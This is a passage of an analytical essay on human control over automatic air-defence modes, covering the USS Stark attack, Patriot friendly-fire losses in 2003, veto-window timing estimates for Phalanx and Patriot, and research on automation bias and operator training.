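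Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority for any Patriot shot. That remark is too old to describe current practice. By contrast, general doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's air defence manual, from the same year, advises delegating authority against ballistic missiles to the lowest practical level. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a newer edition of that manual, dated 6 April 2023. These sources do not establish who may fire a Patriot today, because commanders delegate the authority for a particular theatre and operation and can withdraw it with an order.

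### The cost of leaving it off: USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship never fired a weapon. According to the U.S. Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, its Phalanx gun was in stand-by throughout the attack.

Stark's crew had known of the aircraft for about an hour. At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, came into the combat information center and told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. At about 20:50 the Phalanx operator went to the toilet. The senior fire control technician had given him permission, but the operator told neither the tactical action officer nor the watch officer. At about 20:57 Brindel went to his cabin.

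At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send the Mirage a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. The watch expected the aircraft to fly past. At 21:05 it turned towards the ship, about 32 nautical miles away, and nobody in the room noticed. By the time the tactical action officer saw the change of course, at about 21:07, the pilot was firing the first missile. An officer tried to call the captain but could not reach him. The executive officer had been in the room since 21:04, waiting to discuss administrative business, but did nothing to redirect the watch. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second less than half a minute later.

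The rules of engagement gave Stark's captain the right and the responsibility to protect his ship, and stated that the force did not intend to "absorb a first attack", so a lack of permission was not the problem. Command by negation, which lets a subordinate act quickly unless a superior vetoes the action, did not help either, because the subordinate on Stark saw no reason to act.

The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis explains why he might not have seen one. Iraq was practically a U.S. ally, and in the previous nine months its aircraft had flown 330 missions of this kind and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been a diplomatic disaster. The briefings did warn of an indiscriminate attack, but a crew on watch that has seen jets fly the same path harmlessly many times will find such a warning hard to keep in mind.

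Brindel said he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. This is a sound reason, and it makes crews wary of automatic modes in general. But it doesn't explain what happened that night, because the watch had not put the gun in manual mode either.

Brindel seems to have believed that they had. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported his statement that the gun was in manual during the attack and that there was no time to switch it to automatic. Officials told the newspaper that even in manual it should have raised an alarm, and one called its silence troubling. The simplest explanation for the silence may be the investigators' finding that the gun was in stand-by. The captain also believed that the ship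 was at readiness Condition III Yellow, while the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed that it was at Condition III White. The weapons control officer had therefore not set up his console for the state that the captain thought he had ordered.

It is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The missiles came from near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the crew never turned the ship to give it a clear shot. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its operability tests because of a wire later found to be wrongly connected. The crew had not fired it for training or calibration since 22 March, partly because they mistakenly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. The U.S. Naval Institute nevertheless thinks the gun might have stopped both missiles in automatic mode if the ship had turned, and points out that there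 is no evidence the gun was out of order.

Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer Coontz. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. All of these steps were reversible, and none committed the ship to fire. The Stark's officers, too, could have readied their weapons long before they had to decide whether the Iraqi pilot was hostile.

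The Navy blamed the ship's command. Its investigators concluded that the combat system could have defended the Stark "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported. Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but said that the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The Navy reprimanded him and the tactical action officer, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that both would leave the service. A year later, the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down the Iranian airliner. Officers in the Gulf had to weigh the risk of failing to defend their ship against the risk of firing on a civilian aircraft.

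### A recent close call: USS Gravely

Public evidence is thin on the Gravely incident of January 2024, which looks like the opposite of Stark because a missile got close and Phalanx stopped it. CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, announced only that the Houthis had fired one anti-ship cruise missile at about 23:30 Sanaa time and that Gravely had shot it down without injuries or damage. The announcement doesn't mention Phalanx.

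The reports that Gravely used its gun come from officials who spoke anonymously. Four of them said in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* that American destroyers had shot down earlier missiles much farther away, at eight miles or more, and that this was the first time Gravely had needed the gun since the United States began intercepting Houthi missiles late in 2023. The senior defence official who confirmed the shot to Ziezulewicz denied that the close call meant the attacks were becoming more sophisticated. The command had not specified whether Gravely was the target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024).

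None of these accounts gives the gun's mode. CNN calls Phalanx an automated gun, but that describes the weapon, not its setting that night. An operator could have fired it in manual mode. The incident is therefore good evidence for having a close-in gun working and out of stand-by when a missile arrives, but it can't show that automatic mode saved the ship.

### The cost of having it on

The case against leaving an automatic mode on depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) and 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the 2003 campaign in Iraq. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. At that ratio, a worrying share of a system's alarms can be false even if it almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

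Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system recognises all 9 real missiles and misreads one friendly sortie in 20,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, it would misread about 2 on average (41,000 ÷ 20,000), so it would declare about 11 threats in total. Nearly one in five of those declarations would be wrong, even though the system handled 99.995% of the friendly sorties correctly.

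In general, if F is the number of friendly sorties, e the chance of misreading each one and M the number of real missiles, the friendly share of the declared threats is:

F × e ÷ (F × e + M)

The table shows how this share changes with the error rate and the number of real missiles. All the error rates and the figure of 200 missiles are invented.

| Friendly sorties | Chance of misreading a sortie | Real missiles | Misread sorties | Friendly share of declared threats |
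|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 9 | About 2 | 19% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 9 | About 1 | 10% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 9 | About 8 | 48% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 200 | About 2 | 1% |

The first and last rows describe the same machine with the same error rate. Under heavy missile attack, a declared threat is almost certainly real, and stopping to question it probably wastes time. In a campaign like that of 2003, the same declaration deserves much more suspicion. The Defense Science Board criticized Patriot's largely automatic way of operating as suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

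The error rate in the illustration, one in 20,000, was chosen to give 2 out of 11. Hawley reports that 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft, but because the rate was chosen to match, the agreement is no evidence that it was the true rate. The model also doesn't fit the loss of the F-18 well, because that began with a false track rather than a misread aircraft. Sorties are a crude unit too, since many flights never came near a Patriot, others passed several batteries, and a radar observes each aircraft many times. With some 60 batteries in the field, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, two errors would mean one error per million observations. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since an aircraft with a broken IFF transponder can look suspicious to every battery it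 passes.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator with a reason to doubt the system and enough time to check could refuse to fire after a wrong declaration. But the army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the software, so the same crews might have approved at least one of the shots even in semi-automatic mode.

### The commander's trade-off

To compare the two risks, a commander has to estimate how much more protection automatic mode gives than semi-automatic mode. Three aircrew died in the two shoot-downs of 2003. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine Iraqi missiles would have killed 20 people if it had got through, or 180 in all, and that semi-automatic mode would have spared all three aircrew. Automatic mode would then have saved as many people as it killed if it raised the chance of stopping each missile by about 1.7 percentage points.

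If only the number of lives lost matters, then, a commander who expects missiles will often leave the automatic mode on, and it is easy to see why commanders did in 2003. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, though it acknowledged that these missiles were relatively slow.

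But this count leaves out the effects of lost trust. After two mistakes, the Air Force no longer trusted the batteries and took away their authority. This made the whole force, not just its automatic mode, nearly useless against a sudden attack. A commander who thinks only about the next missile will underestimate this harm. Pilots who don't trust the defences below them may also fly differently or refuse to fly certain routes.

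The commander can also reduce the risk by choosing when to switch automatic mode on. If it is on for only a tenth of the campaign, and friendly flights are spread evenly, the expected number of sorties misread during automatic operation falls from 2 to 0.2 in the first row of the table. The defence loses little if those hours include all nine missile attacks, which requires reliable warning and a crew that switches the mode on and off promptly. Stark's crew had the warning, but nobody connected it with the state of the gun.

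### How long the mode stays on

Constant drone attacks make it harder to use an automatic mode only in emergencies, because there may be no quiet period in which to switch it off. The published accounts of Gravely in the Red Sea describe a campaign of dozens of drones and missiles, but they don't report how long any mode was on. They therefore don't support the conclusion that ships there left their guns on automatic for weeks.

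The better-documented cases concern habits, which varied. Captain Galluch was content to sail with no active Aegis doctrine. Brindel normally kept Phalanx in manual while patrolling near a war between two other countries. The Patriot force in Iraq, by contrast, operated largely automatically through a campaign that averaged about one missile engagement every three days, but the Defense Science Board doesn't report how many hours each battery spent in automatic mode.

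Drones could make a commander more or less likely to use automatic mode. Many are slow, which gives an operator more time to approve each shot and weakens the case for automatic mode. The case is stronger if they arrive in large numbers or together with a cruise missile. Drones also fly at the same heights and speeds as a warship's own helicopter, so a captain who leaves the gun in automatic mode to defend against them has to protect the helicopter in some other way. Switching the gun to manual for every helicopter flight would protect it, but someone would have to remember to switch automatic mode back on each time.

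## How much time a human has to intervene

Anyone who leaves an automatic mode on relies on somebody being able to stop a mistaken shot. How much time that person has depends mainly on distance and speed, so published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

### From the horizon to the ship

The warning time is the time a missile needs to fly from the point of detection to its target:

warning time = detection distance ÷ speed

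Against a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth limits the detection distance. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar can't see a low missile that is still below the horizon. With heights in metres and the result in kilometres, the limit is about

radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards, so the radar horizon is a little farther away than the visible one. For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile at 4 m, the square roots are about 4.5 and 2, and the horizon is about 27 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 89 seconds. At 900 m/s it takes 30 seconds.

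The distance to the radar horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height, so doubling that height to 40 m adds less than 8 km, or 25 seconds against the slower missile.

In practice the warning is often shorter. A small missile close to the waves is hard to pick out from the echoes of the sea, and the system needs several detections before it has a track. The humid air just above the water can carry radar waves past the horizon, but it can also weaken them so much that a low missile stays hidden until it is far closer.

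*Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a page from a Navy training manual, puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it at less than a minute. Both people and machines have to do their work in that time. The manual refers to missiles flying at Mach 0.9 (about 300 m/s) and at Mach 2 or more. The slower missiles cover about 18 km in a minute, so the manual's figure is of the same order as the estimate from the horizon.

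### The veto window

For most of the warning time the supervisor of an automatic gun has nothing to veto, because the system hasn't yet picked the target. The veto window is the time between the system's declaring a target and its firing, in which a human can stop it:

veto window = (distance at declaration − distance at firing) ÷ speed

The Navy's public fact file on Phalanx doesn't give the distance at which the gun declares a threat or the distance at which it engages. NavWeaps, a reference website that draws on published handbooks, gives approximate distances for Block 1, a version that entered service in 1988. In automatic control, the gun ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 m and engages at about 3,600 m. If the ranking counts as the declaration, a human can intervene while the threat covers the 5,500 m in between, which takes about 18 seconds at 300 m/s and 6 seconds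 at 900 m/s.

The table divides the whole flight from the horizon, with the same antenna and missile as before.

| Part of the flight | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to declaration (27 km to 9.1 km) | 59 s | 20 s |
| Declaration to firing (the veto window) | 18 s | 6 s |
| Firing to impact, if nothing stops the missile | 12 s | 4 s |
| Total | 89 s | 30 s |

These numbers are accurate to within a factor of two at best. NavWeaps gives the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 m, less than half the distance at which it supposedly engages, so "engage" may not mean the first shot. Even if the gun held its fire until the missile was 1,490 m away, the window would only grow to about 25 seconds for the slower missile and 8 seconds for the faster one. The Navy has also upgraded the gun several times since 1988.

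The formula assumes a constant speed, but some missiles change speed in flight. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report on ship defences by the audit office of the US Congress, lists a Russian missile that cruises below the speed of sound and finishes above it. The time a human has to intervene against such a missile depends on its speed in the last few kilometres.

An operator needs the veto mostly for targets other than missiles, many of which are slower. If the gun applied the same two distances to a helicopter at 70 m/s, the crew would have 79 seconds to stop the gun from firing, and for a jet at 250 m/s they would have 22 seconds. The supervisor therefore tends to have the most time when the target is most likely to be friendly.

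A false missile track, like the one behind the loss of the F-18 in 2003, crosses the screen at the speed of a real missile, so the operator has no more time to intervene than in a real attack.

### What a person can do in that time

To stop a shot, the operator has to notice that the system has declared a target, understand what the target is, decide that the system is wrong, and operate the control. What is left over is

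time left = veto window − (noticing + understanding + deciding + acting)

A person waiting for a light takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when it comes on. That figure doesn't show that an 18-second window is long enough for a veto, because it covers only seeing a signal and moving a finger. It leaves out the judgement that makes the veto useful. The operator's display already indicates a hostile missile, since it reflects the same evidence that led the system to declare one, so the operator needs a reason from somewhere else to disagree.

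The response times in the next table are invented, to show where the limits lie. They include all four steps.

| What the operator does | Response time | Left at 300 m/s | Left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the track is friendly and presses the control | 2 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Reads the display and decides alone | 8 s | 10 s | 2 s too late |
| Asks someone else in the room first | 15 s | 3 s | 9 s too late |
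| Tries to reach the pilot by radio | 30 s | 12 s too late | 24 s too late |

Whatever the true response times are, an operator who takes longer than about 18 seconds against the slower missile, or 6 against the faster one, has no time left to intervene. Only the first operator in the table, who did the thinking beforehand, responds in time against both missiles.

A figure from recent combat suggests that the middle rows aren't pessimistic. The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during a deployment of almost eight months. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that the response to an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and whether their weapons could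 reach it, and make sure that nobody was out on deck.

Robertson's figure was an estimate, and he didn't say when he started counting or how much of the time the computers used. But his crew was practised and expected to be attacked. An unprepared crew can be far slower. The Stark's tactical action officer, for example, took about two minutes to notice that the Iraqi jet had turned. Long, quiet watches make this first step of noticing even slower.

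An operator can also act in time without exercising any judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation's warning, at talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgement. The same is true of an operator who reflexively vetoes shots or lets them all go ahead.

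Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose operator has the right to override it but very little time to do so, and ask whether a human controls it. They call for guidelines on when a person can really use that right, and say that this isn't only a technical matter. But the operator must at least have as much time as a competent person needs to find a reason to disagree. Otherwise, the right to override is almost useless for that target, even though the override mechanism works.

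### Rockets, ballistic missiles and aircraft

A vehicle protection system has far less time to react than a ship's gun. A rocket fired from 100 m away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second. Even the quickest button press would use up most of that time, and the system has to hit the rocket before it reaches the vehicle. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) counts these systems, along with missile defences, among the weapons that already carry out critical steps of an engagement autonomously, and warns that people may have little or no ability to intervene when such a system fails.

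The same rocket fired from 3 km away would take ten seconds to arrive, and a very alert crew might have time to veto the interception. But the crew can't choose where the attacker stands, so a system meant to stop a rocket fired from 100 m has to be in automatic mode before the attacker fires.

Ballistic missiles fly much farther, so their flight takes longer. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the trajectory that needs the least speed for its range flies for about

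flight time ≈ √(2 × range ÷ g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a range of 300 km this comes to about 250 seconds, or a little over four minutes. A Patriot crew gets the benefit of those minutes only if someone else sees the launch and passes the warning on at once.

The battery's own radar detects the missile later. If it does so at 100 km, a round number and not a published figure for Patriot, a missile travelling at about 1,700 m/s arrives within a minute, and the battery has to launch before then. A minute is longer than Phalanx allows, but Robertson's nine to 20 seconds were also for ballistic missiles. Even a missile with a long flight may therefore leave the defender little time to respond after detecting it.

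An ordinary aircraft flying at 250 m/s would take almost seven minutes to cover the same 100 km. That is enough time to call the pilot, compare the track with planned flights and ask the battalion. The two operators in the shelter can realistically check aircraft one at a time, but they have hardly any time to check a missile.

### Three moments of control

According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), meaningful control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between a person's decision and its outcome, and on what might change in that time. People can control an automatic mode before they activate it, while they can still veto a launch, and after launch.

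Humans may have hours or months to think before activation, as with the doctrine statements for Aegis. Firlej and Taeihagh call the testing and legal review before a weapon enters service "control by design", and the power to stop it in action "finger on the button". The decision to activate falls between the two, because the commander knows the likely traffic but none of the individual targets.

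During the veto window, the crew has a particular target to examine but only seconds to do so. Some systems may offer no window. According to GAO, the automatic mode of Sea Sparrow, a ship-launched missile system, starts the firing command when the target becomes engageable. If a target is already within reach when the system first tracks it, it becomes engageable almost at once, and the crew has only the computer's processing time in which to intervene.

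How much a human can intervene after launch depends on the weapon, and bullets can't be called back. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to react to the sound of the gun, it fires about 150 more rounds. NavWeaps gives a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 m for one type of round used by the land-based version. These rounds self-destruct in the air to protect people below.

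A guided missile leaves more time. Sea Sparrow flies for 6 to 25 seconds, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). The ship's radar must illuminate the target throughout the flight because the missile homes in on the reflection, so the crew keeps some control over the missile after launch. The study describes the fire control system as "manned only to intervene in automatic process", so the operator's job continues during the flight.

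The extra time after launch means less time before it. To hit a 300 m/s missile 6.5 km from the ship after the interceptor has flown for 25 seconds, the crew has to launch while the missile is still 14 km away, because it covers 7.5 km in that time. With a longer-range weapon, the crew therefore has to commit sooner and with less information, but has more time after launch to reverse the decision.

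### Whether earlier detection solves the problem

All these times arguably depend on where the radar is. If the ship detects the missile sooner, its crew has longer to think. GAO called extra reaction time the key to defeating future cruise missiles.

The objection is strong on distance alone. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m has a horizon of about 234 km for the same low missile, against 27 km for the one on the mast. If the radar is powerful enough, that gives 13 minutes' warning at 300 m/s and over four minutes at 900 m/s. In many cases, the missile's range then limits the warning time. GAO lists the French Exocet, the type that hit the Stark, with a range of about 45 miles (72 km), which it covers in four minutes at 300 m/s.

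Shared data can help a ship in the same way. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability programme lets ships and aircraft share radar data and combine it into common tracks. In 2000, GAO reported that no two ships in a force could see the same radar picture, and that the Navy was still trying to make the network and Aegis work together. With such a network, a crew can start to identify an object before it rises over their own horizon. By the time their gun declares it, they may be like the operator who needs only two seconds.

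But navies can also use the time to fire sooner. According to GAO, the shared tracks would be good enough for ships to engage targets "without any additional processing or human intervention". Before the Gravely incident, the shortest distance at which American destroyers had stopped Houthi missiles was eight miles, according to CNN. A missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in about 43 seconds. Firing at eight miles is sensible because it leaves time for a second shot if the first one misses, but the crew can no longer use those seconds to decide whether to fire.

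Passing on radar tracks also takes time. The National Academies recommended airborne radars against low-flying cruise missiles, but pointed out that someone has to pass the radars' tracks to an authority that can release a weapon, and that the defenders then have to guide the weapon to its target. Earlier detection allows more time for the weapons that fire before Phalanx, but it doesn't change the veto window of Phalanx itself, which depends on the gun's two distances.

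Faster missiles use up part of the gain. To keep 89 seconds of warning against a missile at 900 m/s, a ship would need to see it 80 km away, which would take an antenna about 300 m above the sea. Only an aircraft or a balloon can carry an antenna that high. Close to the ship, a higher antenna adds no time. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts some supersonic missiles at half a mile to a mile per second, fast enough to cover the 5,500 m of the Phalanx estimate in three and a half to seven seconds. Designers can save time in other ways, as with SeaRAM, which launches its missile on a flat path and so takes a few seconds less than a system that launches straight up. The operator could use those seconds, though a navy may prefer to intercept the missile earlier.

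Mass attacks are harder to plan for. If several targets arrive together and one person has to judge them all, the time for each is roughly

time per target = window ÷ number of targets

If all six threats that Phalanx ranks came in at 300 m/s, the operator would have three seconds for each. With four minutes of warning, the operator would have 40 seconds for each of six targets, 12 seconds for each of 20, or four seconds for each of 60. Earlier detection therefore lets people supervise a larger attack, but a large enough attack would still leave them only able to watch.

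Whether a day's threats amount to a mass attack in this sense depends on how many arrive in the same minute, which daily totals don't show. The Carney faced 19 threats on 19 October 2023. On 26 December, the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours, as Nieberg recounts. Spread evenly, that would be one every 35 minutes, which is ample time to judge each of them.

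### Which systems a person can supervise target by target

The table orders the cases by how much time a human has to intervene, assuming one target at a time. The Patriot rows use the invented detection distance of 100 km and a ballistic missile with a range of 300 km.

| Case | Time available | Can a person judge each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection, rocket from 100 m | 0.3 s until impact | No |
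| Phalanx, missile at 900 m/s | About 6 s to veto | Only if someone identified the track beforehand |
| Phalanx, missile at 300 m/s | About 18 s to veto | Sometimes, without consulting anyone outside the room |
| Warship, anti-ship ballistic missile | 9 to 20 s for the whole response (Nieberg) | Barely |
| Patriot, ballistic missile | About 1 minute until impact, or 4 with warning of the launch | For a few missiles, with early warning |
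| Patriot, aircraft | Almost 7 minutes until arrival | Yes, unless many come at once |

For vehicle protection systems, and for Phalanx against fast missiles, human control lies almost entirely in the decision to switch the system on, because the person at the console cannot meaningfully check each shot. Aircraft leave enough time to decide on each target, so a crew that puts Patriot in automatic mode against them gives up a check it could have kept, unless the attack is very large. With ballistic missiles and slower cruise missiles, whether a crew can decide on each target depends on how much warning it gets and how many missiles arrive.

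Even when the veto window is too short to use, the supervisor can watch for changes that make it a mistake to leave the automatic mode on. There are usually minutes of notice when a helicopter is preparing to take off or an airliner has left its route, so an operator can switch the mode off without having to react faster than the gun.

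## Supervising a system that is on

Once an automatic mode is on, the operator mostly watches, a role engineers call supervisory control. The operator has to stay alert through uneventful hours, know what the system is tracking and why it gave each track its label, notice when a label is wrong, and step in before the system fires. An operator who has stopped paying attention won't notice a wrong label, and one who notices it but doesn't understand how the system chose it may not dare to overrule it.

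Some wrong labels are hard to avoid because the criteria have to be loose. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, explain that designers program a range of flight profiles. The range has to be wide enough to catch a missile flying slightly slower than expected, so it also includes some objects that aren't missiles. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2003 found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. A crew that knew this would have had a reason to doubt the label.

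### Why watching is hard

Operators' attention fades when nothing happens. After the shoot-downs of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the home of the Army's air defence branch at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Iraq, some 60 Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in 30 days, so most crews probably never fired. If two crews shared a battery in 12-hour shifts, each would have spent 360 hours at the consoles in that time. Hawley points out that such watching is hard, stressful mental work, and he considers it unrealistic to expect people to keep it up.

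Even an alert operator can believe whatever the display shows. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore supervise a consistently accurate weapon less well than one that often fails.

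In automatic mode, an operator can go along with the system by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An operator who shares that attitude may prefer to let a doubtful shot go ahead rather than veto it and perhaps let a missile through.

In May 2025, their own experiment asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target in a hypothetical scenario. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. This is mildly encouraging for training, but cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, so the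 experiment can't show how well the same people would watch an automatic weapon through a night shift.

Operators also need situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. They build it up as they make each decision themselves, and tend to lose it when they only watch. According to Hawley, there is considerable evidence that operators who only watch are slower to notice that something is abnormal and slower to take over. He thinks Vane's "minute of panic" was the crew's scramble to work out what was going on. Bode and Watts add that operators may have no workable idea of how the machine makes its decisions, so they have to second-guess it.

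Operators who rarely handle an engagement themselves also get worse at it over months. Pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls have the same problem. Simulators only partly solve it, because the situations that call for a human are extreme ones, which are the hardest to train for. A unit could run its system in semi-automatic mode during quiet periods, which would give the crew practice and something to do, but the system would then respond more slowly to a missile that appeared without warning.

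### The Army's assessment of its Patriot crews

In early 2004 Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the two shoot-downs. He was worried about what he called a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and their "absolute trust in automation". Boards of inquiry had already examined both incidents in detail, so he wanted to know instead how the air defence branch had got into a situation where such incidents were almost inevitable.

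Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the laboratory's team spent most of that summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment and soldiers to each other.) The team briefed Vane in October. It had done a case study, without a comparison group or an experiment, so it could explain how the failures were connected but couldn't measure how much each one had contributed. Some of the evidence was classified.

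The team traced the problem to the system's design. Developers had automated functions without working out which tasks this left to the operators or whether people could perform them. The team called this "undisciplined automation". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers didn't fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures didn't cover it. Users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

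Training made things worse because the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by repeating routines. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills". Crews who performed them well thought they were ready for combat, and the official evaluations reinforced this belief because they measured the same drills. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery and battalion control stations, where they had to make the hardest judgements. Crews also learned from the branch's culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

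Bode and Watts quote the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss as saying that the crew launched the missile after the track had met all the classification criteria. They also quote Scharre as saying that the person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. A human therefore took part in the decision, but that did not prevent the loss. Better training might have changed the result if the crew had about a minute to decide, as the British inquiry found, but probably not if they had less than ten seconds, as Hawley writes.

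The team was careful not to put too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army had trained them to do. It made two recommendations:

- The Army should re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the command arrangements, so that soldiers and not the system make the final decision to fire.
- It should develop more expert crews and reconsider how much expertise such a lethal system requires.

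Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that he deliberately used the word "expertise" to mean the ability to think critically about a situation as it develops, which takes far longer to acquire than a set of drills. The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations soon afterwards, and wanted Patriot's simulations to include confusing scenarios with surprises for the crew.

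Hawley had a theory before he started, but he had put it in writing before the accident. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he warned of trouble if the Army kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He says a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The earlier warning makes hindsight a less likely explanation for his findings, though the story comes from Hawley himself.

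New Patriot software tested in 2006 fixed many things, but many of the human problems of 2003 returned. The crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and during the test, friendly-fire incidents (presumably simulated) and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

### What had changed by 2017

Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Operators who can't tell a right classification from a wrong one have no basis for stopping a bad shot. The same supervised mode can therefore give real human control or almost none, depending on the crew, so the mode's name is of little use to a commander.

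By then the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Trainees practised with incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about its classifications. The Army had also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to approve each engagement.

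The training had not become much longer, however, and the Army had not adopted the new methods the laboratory recommended. Hawley's team had tried a course built on deliberate practice, in which trainees work on hard cases that stretch their skills, with good results. But units got the extra training equipment without the new teaching method, as he complained in Armed Forces Journal. According to the research he cites there, becoming even a competent operator takes several years of full-time work, and the Army's personnel system moved people on before then. In tests of later software, crews still had incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events did not follow the script.

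Hawley wants much better training, but he also calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. These views are compatible if training makes crews more likely to veto correctly but still not reliable at it. A force would then need expert crews and would still have to limit when it uses the automatic mode.

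### Four case studies and a catalogue

Patriot could be an unusually bad case. Bode and Watts looked more widely, cataloguing the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and studying four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that operators have ended up in "minimal but impossibly complex roles" as automation has taken over more tasks. The operator often does little more than approve or veto, but a sound veto requires knowing how the system works, where it tends to fail and what else is in the sky, all within seconds.

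They also argue that years of practice have led armed forces to treat this reduced role as normal, without anyone openly deciding that it is acceptable. In their view, human control is meaningful only if operators understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and are able to question its selections.

Their account of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 illustrates the claim. An Iranian crew shot the airliner down over Tehran in January 2020 with a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a vehicle, killing all 176 people on board. The crew apparently lacked a full picture of the air traffic around it. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles and asked for authorisation to fire, but couldn't reach its superiors. It had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor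 all pointed to an airliner, but nobody in the vehicle recognised this in time.

The four cases are weaker evidence about automatic modes than about air defence in general:

| Case | Weapon | Mode or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis | The captain decided to fire |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 2014 | Buk | Uncertain |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | Unclear, but probably manual |
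| British Tornado and US Navy F-18, 2003 | Patriot | The crew launched at the Tornado; automatic against ballistic missiles for the F-18 |

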